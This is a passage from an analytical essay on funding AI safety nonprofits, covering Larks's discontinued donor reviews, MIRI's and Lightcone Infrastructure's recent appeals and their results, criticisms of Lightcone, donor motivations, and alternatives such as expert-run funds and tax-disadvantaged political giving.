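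Conflicts of interest were harder to deal with. In 2016 Larks complained that the disclosures section of Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI was painful to read, because reviewers and subjects shared houses and dated one another's colleagues. Larks's own disclosures in 2018 included a summer fellowship at MIRI under its old name, an application to the Future of Humanity Institute that did not lead to a position, and friends at about ten organisations. Larks suggested that readers worried about favouritism give extra weight to the groups where Larks had no friends.

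By 2021 Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest and could no longer disclose them all because of another ethical obligation. Larks therefore told readers to assume a conflict with every organisation in the review. One commenter objected that such a broad warning was useless, and suggested labelling each conflict as mild or serious. Larks agreed that this would be more useful and had drafted something similar, but could not reveal even that a conflict with a particular group existed. The admission was honest, but readers could not use it to correct for any bias.

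The reviews also depended on the organisations' goodwill. Larks sent them drafts and relied on them for financial figures. In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute asked to be left out, and Larks mostly complied, despite thinking it might have been a strong candidate for donations.

### Why the reviews stopped

Larks ended the series in August 2022 because of the time it took, the conflicts, and the belief that small donors could now add little. Larks later described the reviews as a huge amount of somewhat painful work and said it was never clear how many people they helped. Some donors said they had used them, occasionally years afterwards.

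Replies to Larks in 2022 suggested that the audience for the reviews had changed. Nuño Sempere, who had examined how the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants had turned out, proposed hiring a research assistant and thought the reviews might now do the most good by changing the minds of large funders. Ozzie Gooen thought they might be worth more than ever because many more decisions were being made, though Larks's time had also become more valuable. Austin Chen of Manifund later offered to pay for reviews of 2022 and 2023, but the series still ends with 2021.

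Larks's case against small donors sorted organisations into those that large funders backed, those they had rejected and those they had never heard of. Lightcone does not fit these categories, because its large funders know it well but Good Ventures' exit, SFF's recusals and the FTX settlement have all reduced what it receives from them. Rose wrote that readers who share Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it among their best options for giving. A small donor who gives to Lightcone is therefore not necessarily overruling an expert who evaluated and rejected it.

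Larks assumed that a large funder's decision reflects its opinion of the work, but it may instead reflect the funder's other commitments, a legal dispute or personal friendships. Small donors can therefore find good charities that large funders passed over, but any rejected charity can claim to be one of them. Rose's comments support only part of Lightcone's account. The broader claim, that staff at several funders consider Lightcone highly cost-effective, rests on Lightcone's own report of their views.

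A gift to Lightcone may still cause some funging, because SFF's recommenders may give less to an organisation that they expect to raise a lot from the public. Small donors still have a case for giving because this effect is probably partial, whereas Larks thought it was nearly total for groups with secure institutional support.

### Who reviews the appeals now

The nearest thing to a successor is the Big Nonprofits Post by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI. He published editions in 2024 and 2025, drawing on his work as a recommender for SFF. That role gave him an advantage over Larks because recommenders see applications that the public does not. The post also covers organisations outside AI safety, but it offers recommendations more than detailed analysis. In the entry that Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted in its 2025 appeal, Mowshowitz rated both Lightcone's need for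 funding and his own confidence as "High" and explained the choice in a few paragraphs. He did not try to measure a year's output against that year's budget.

Mowshowitz ranked Lightcone first across all categories and thought it could make excellent use of more than ten times its roughly $3 million budget. This is almost the opposite of Rose's guess about diminishing returns, and Mowshowitz's entry offers little evidence to settle the disagreement. Mowshowitz also sat on the board of the organisation that used to house Lightcone, published on LessWrong and had known the staff for years. Unlike Larks in 2021, Mowshowitz could name these conflicts, so readers can discount the praise accordingly. The praise and an SFF grant may not be independent endorsements, since both may draw on the same applications and circle of people.

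Michael Dickens, an individual donor who publishes reviews of where to give, first asks what kind of work matters most, and then which organisation does it best. The answer to the first question affected Dickens's view of Lightcone. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, a gift to Lightcone is worth two points, twice as much as a gift to an average safety group. But Dickens supposed that well-directed policy work was worth five points, and so preferred to fund that.

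Dickens made up these numbers as an illustration, and they make the disagreement easy to find. A reader who thinks policy work is worth less than two points should prefer Lightcone. Larks's method could not have settled this, because it compared research groups with one another and Larks was skeptical of public policy campaigns from the start. But a donor who rejects Dickens's view of policy will get less help from the rest of the review, whereas Larks's summaries and budget figures helped even people who disagreed with the verdict.

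The "shallow review" of alignment research, a recurring survey of who is working on which technical problem, comes closer to Larks in the amount of reading involved. But it says directing donations is not its main aim, and donors cannot tell from a survey of research projects which ones are short of money.

Readers do some checking in the comments under the appeals. One reader of Lightcone's 2024 appeal calculated that six employees cost $1.4 million in salaries, or about $230,000 each, and asked whether an organisation fighting for survival should halve their pay. This was a fair question, and one an analyst would ask, but the reader could ask it only because Lightcone had published the salary figures. Nobody in the thread was responsible for asking MIRI the same question.

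Money is one reason no standing evaluator has taken over. Larks's 2021 review repeated a point by Linch, a regular EA Forum writer, that almost everyone able to assess these organisations had either taken Open Philanthropy's money or might want it one day. An independent evaluator would also need money to pay its staff. The obvious backer is the funder that supplies most of the field's grants, but it is also one of the institutions whose judgement most needs checking.

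## What the appeals have raised, and the arguments over them

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser was the largest in its history but raised only $3.4 million of its $6 million target. Donors gave $1.8 million of that, and SFF's match supplied the rest.

The appeal was partly a test of whether MIRI's past donors would support its new work. About 350 people gave, and past donors supplied most of the money.

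| MIRI's donors | Number | Share of donations | Approximate sum | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | $1.12M | $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | $0.68M | $3,500 |

The averages may be too high because MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person. Only about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more, so a minority of larger gifts probably made up much of the total. The figure of 155 returning donors is hard to judge without knowing how many past donors MIRI had. MIRI also thought weak cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced its donations, since donors who held cryptocurrency had supported it well in earlier booms.

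Most of the money came late. By the end of Christmas Eve, MIRI had received $514,853, less than a third of what it needed to earn the full match. Another $1.29 million arrived after that, including $582,427 on New Year's Eve. The tax and matching deadlines fell on the same day, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. But a donor deciding on Christmas Eve had good reason to think that MIRI would miss part of the match, and that a gift would bring in extra matching money.

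### The larger gifts that followed

In early 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million, completing its fundraising target, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as all of MIRI's December donors combined.

In hindsight, these gifts make the public's money look less important. With both gifts but no other donations in December, MIRI would have had $22.9 million, almost three years' spending at its planned rate. But the gifts might not have come without the appeal. The anonymous donor offered to complete a target that MIRI had published for the fundraiser. MIRI has not said what prompted Moskovitz's gift, which may have been unrelated to the appeal.

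With this money added to its reserves, MIRI had about $26.3 million. If it spends $8 million in 2026 and receives nothing else, it will end the year with $18.3 million, enough to meet its two-year rule for an annual budget of up to about $9.1 million. It therefore has little need for another appeal this December unless it wants to grow quickly. In early November, MIRI was giving away 1,000 electronic copies of its book, and its latest announcements did not include a new fundraiser.

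### What Lightcone raised

Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal raised just over two thirds of its target. The result of the 2025 appeal is less clear. In August 2026, Lightcone's every.org page showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters.

The full total is probably higher, because donors in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom can give through other organisations, and Lightcone accepts large gifts of cryptocurrency directly. SFF's match on the recorded donations would add about $182,000, making $1.64 million. Lightcone stayed open, and on these figures it passed the $1.4 million it needed to survive. To reach the $2 million it needed to carry on as before, it would have had to receive about $320,000 more by other routes, plus the match on that amount.

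The 69 supporters gave an average of about $21,000, roughly four times MIRI's average. "Ordinary readers" is a loose description of people who can give that much, even if they are far from billionaires.

### The EA Forum's giving season

The EA Forum has tried to make public fundraising easier with a giving season near the end of the year. During Marginal Funding Week, organisations explain what they would do with more money. In the Donation Election, users vote on how to divide a pot of donations among charities.

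The posts have raised small sums. One estimate attributes $130,000 to $150,000 in donations to the 2024 posts, less than a tenth of what MIRI alone received from its donors the next year. The estimate could be too low, since few people report what persuaded them to give, but the sums would still be small unless it is far too low.

In the 2025 election, 314 people voted, and no AI safety group was among the three winners. The voters may still value AI safety. The forum's users also care about animals and global poverty, and some may have assumed that AI safety groups could get money from large funders. But an AI safety nonprofit can't expect much of the forum's money just by taking part.

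### Do appeals benefit anyone else?

Larks, who had stopped reviewing AI safety organisations the year before, argued in a 2023 essay that public fundraising has two benefits besides money. It draws new people into the field and exposes organisations to criticism. If money were the only benefit, many organisations would be right not to fundraise publicly. The other two benefits go largely to other organisations and donors, while the organisation making the appeal does the work and takes the criticism. Larks concluded that organisations do too little public fundraising.

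This is the standard economic argument about activities whose benefits go partly to other people. Whether it applies here depends on how large those benefits are, and several people who replied to Larks doubted they were large.

Ben West thought that small donors engage less deeply than large ones. This is to be expected, since someone giving $1 million can sensibly spend weeks investigating, while someone giving $1,000 would soon use up time worth more than the gift. But when scrutiny is public, not every donor has to investigate. When Arepo asked MIRI about its failed projects, everyone else considering a gift could read the question and the answer. Other donors learn nothing from a large donor's private call, though the questions asked there may be better.

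The evidence on recruitment is weaker. One donor to Lightcone in 2025 gave about two weeks' pay, after a year that included two weeks at Lighthaven, several conference talks and many meetups. This person was deeply involved well before donating. If that is typical, involvement leads to donations more often than the reverse. MIRI's 195 new donors are better evidence for Larks's argument, but they were new to MIRI and may have supported other AI safety groups for years.

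That possibility matters for David T's objection that appeals to the same community divide a fixed pool of money. Some donors do give from a fixed budget. One full-time alignment researcher gave Lightcone everything they had set aside that year for reducing existential risk, which left nothing for other groups working on those risks. Another donor, in Australia, planned to give $3,000 to MIRI and $1,500 to Lightcone if they could get a tax deduction by swapping donations with someone abroad, and $2,000 and $1,000 otherwise. This donor was splitting a budget between the two groups, but the deduction would have raised the total by half, from $3,000 to $4,500.

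The pool may also grow as more people become rich. Anthropic's share sale alone left nearly 600 people worth at least $100 million, according to WNYC's *Where Else Are You Giving This Giving Tuesday?* For now, though, David T's objection seems largely right about donors who already read these forums. An appeal can still do some good by moving their money to a better organisation, but the gain is then only the difference between what the two organisations would achieve with it, which is much smaller than the value of the whole gift.

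DC raised the possibility that organisations ask the public because better-informed funders have turned them down. A donor who answers every appeal would then end up funding the organisations those funders rejected. Our two cases give this only limited support. No funder had publicly rejected MIRI, and Moskovitz gave it $10 million weeks after its appeal closed. Good Ventures did stop funding Lightcone, but said this was not a judgment on its work. Still, these are two of the field's best-known organisations, and DC's warning is more likely to apply to a group few people have heard of.

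Public fundraising can also cause mission creep, in which an organisation gradually takes on work outside its original purpose because that work attracts donors. Appeals favour projects with impressive numbers, such as page views, over less visible maintenance. In October 2025 Lightcone staff worked through the night on the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the US Democratic Party should reform itself. Lightcone called this a weird project for it to work on, but thought better government would improve humanity's chances. The client paid the market rate, so donors probably didn't subsidise the work much. Even so, someone who gave money for a discussion forum could fairly be surprised that its staff were working on party politics.

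### The criticism of Lightcone

Lightcone's appeals have attracted a lot of criticism, which makes them a good test of Larks's claim about it. Mikhail Samin argued on the EA Forum that people trying to do the most good should not give to Lightcone. Samin claimed that some past donors regretted their gifts after learning more about Lightcone's policies, and that its head, Oliver Habryka, put personal conflicts above shared goals. Samin also objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke, and said that LessWrong cost much less to run than Lightcone spends.

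Outsiders can't easily check the claims about regretful donors or Habryka's character. The objection about Altman is a disagreement over principle. Lighthaven covers most of its costs by renting space to outside groups, so if it turned away events that some donors dislike, other clients or donors would have to make up the lost rent. Donors would disagree about whether a stricter policy is worth the money.

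Samin is right that LessWrong costs less than Lightcone as a whole, but running the site involves more than hosting it. The number of new posts more than tripled in 2025, and staff had to sort through them because many were written by AI in breach of the site's rules. Lightcone also spent about eight months of staff time rewriting the site's code, a decision its employees disagreed about. A leaner operator might have skipped the rewrite, but Habryka did not expect to be willing to run the site on a much smaller budget for long, so someone else would have to take it over. One reader suggested planning for a forum that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fund.

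Lightcone reprinted Samin's summary in its appeal, among mostly favourable outside opinions. It labelled the summary a recommendation against giving and added no rebuttal there. This is roughly what Larks hoped for, since people about to donate saw the case against doing so. A donor who had once given $100,000 also publicly declined to repeat the gift. Foundations, by contrast, usually reject applicants privately, so other funders rarely learn of these rejections.

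Another complaint was that donors couldn't choose which of Lightcone's projects to support. One commenter valued Lighthaven much more than LessWrong and wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations. Earmarking alone would change the projects' budgets only if the gifts reserved for Lighthaven exceeded what Lightcone would have spent on it anyway. Lighthaven used about $400,000 of donations for its ordinary costs in 2025. If someone gave $50,000 for Lighthaven only, Lightcone could move $50,000 of its unrestricted money from the venue to LessWrong, leaving both budgets unchanged.

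A full split would solve that problem but would make it harder to run joint projects such as Inkhaven, a residency Lightcone ran at Lighthaven in November 2025 for 41 writers who each published a post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, a score based on readers' votes, compared with 28 for the rest.

Those numbers would not have impressed the same commenter, who argued that LessWrong's growth might come from writers who would otherwise have kept their own blogs. The commenter also argued that giving some users' votes more weight encourages groupthink, an objection that high karma does not answer. Lightcone admitted that its traffic figures probably overstated the year's growth by about a factor of two, because AI agents now visit the site too. It also admitted that it was not obvious that spreading its ideas had made the world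 better.

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, raised one of the most serious doubts, although he and his wife gave $10,000 in response to the 2024 appeal. He thought political leaders' response to AI risk might depend on whom they associated with the idea. If they would have listened to eminent professors but were put off by "nerdy weirdos like many of us here", LessWrong might have done more harm than good. He still considered Lightcone one of the best places to give. Donation totals can't settle this doubt, because people put off by LessWrong would not be among its donors.

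### Why people gave

Many of Lightcone's donors gave for reasons other than how much good they expected their money to do, so the amount an appeal raises does not reliably measure that expectation.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 in response to the 2024 appeal because LessWrong had been so useful to him that donating seemed "a cooperative and virtuous move". He tried to choose an amount that would keep the site reasonably well funded if every user followed a similar policy. He usually gives larger sums to fewer causes, and warned readers not to interpret the gift as a stronger endorsement than it was. He thought other opportunities were probably better once Lightcone had the roughly $3 million it needed to avoid serious cuts. Another donor gave $5,000 for similar reasons and said LessWrong deserved some credit for a career change that had raised their income.

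Lightcone Infrastructure gives donors a T-shirt for donations above $1,000 and a plaque on its campus for donations above $2,000. It will name a room or a gazebo after someone who gives more than $20,000. A donor on its every.org page praised Lightcone and its community as "unusually honest" and said they preferred to support people who openly disagreed with them.

These are good reasons to give. Greenblatt's approach is a sensible response to free-riding, since anyone can read LessWrong without paying. Lightcone estimated in 2024 that LessWrong had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users. Raising $2 million would take $667 from each of 3,000 users, or $67 from each of 30,000. The 69 supporters on every.org are about 2% of the lower estimate, so the appeal seems to have collected money from very few of the people who benefit.

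This also makes it hard to learn much from the total raised. A useful website with grateful, well-paid readers can raise far more than a group doing better work for people who will never hear of it. A low total wouldn't show that users thought LessWrong was worthless either, since most of those who value it gave nothing.

### Where else the money could go

Donors who distrust both appeals and their own judgement can give through a fund run by experts, as Larks did in 2021. Experts can compare hundreds of applications, including those from people too little known to run a successful public appeal.

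This option is changing quickly. The fund that Larks chose has since closed. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) said he had not had time to update his annual guide to nonprofits, and instead discussed Lightcone's new grantmaking platform and some top options for donors.

Lightcone Commons pays evaluators to assess applications and lets funders decide whose advice to follow. It charges funders 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators. When several funders like the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one funder is giving $9 million and another $1 million, and both want to support a project that needs $100,000, the first pays $90,000 and the second $10,000. The split is meant to stop funders from waiting for each other to pay first, a common cause of funging.

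The platform is aimed mainly at people with millions to give, and using it means trusting Lightcone. Lightcone has acknowledged that building grantmaking systems that also fund it could create bad incentives. Expert-run funds also don't use what small donors know first-hand.

The rival recommendation is to give to political advocacy, including groups and candidates that can't offer a tax deduction. American charities may not campaign for candidates and can do only limited lobbying, so foundations and donors who want a deduction tend to avoid this work. Large donors also can't fully replace small ones. Federal law limited an individual's gifts to a congressional candidate to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, although large donors can spend unlimited amounts through independent groups.

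Political gifts don't get the tax deduction that charitable gifts do. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, $1,000 of after-tax money pays for a charitable gift of about $1,540 but a political gift of only $1,000. Political work therefore has to do more than about 1.54 times as much good per dollar received to be the better choice. In Michael Dickens's illustration, a gift to Lightcone was worth two points and the same gift to well-directed policy work was worth five. The deduction raises Lightcone's score to about three, which is still lower than policy work's five. But for a donor who thinks policy work is worth only two and a half points, Lightcone would be the better choice.

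Political groups also have less reason to appeal at the end of the year, because gifts to them have no 31 December deadline for a tax deduction. A donor who chooses only among the December appeals may never consider these groups.
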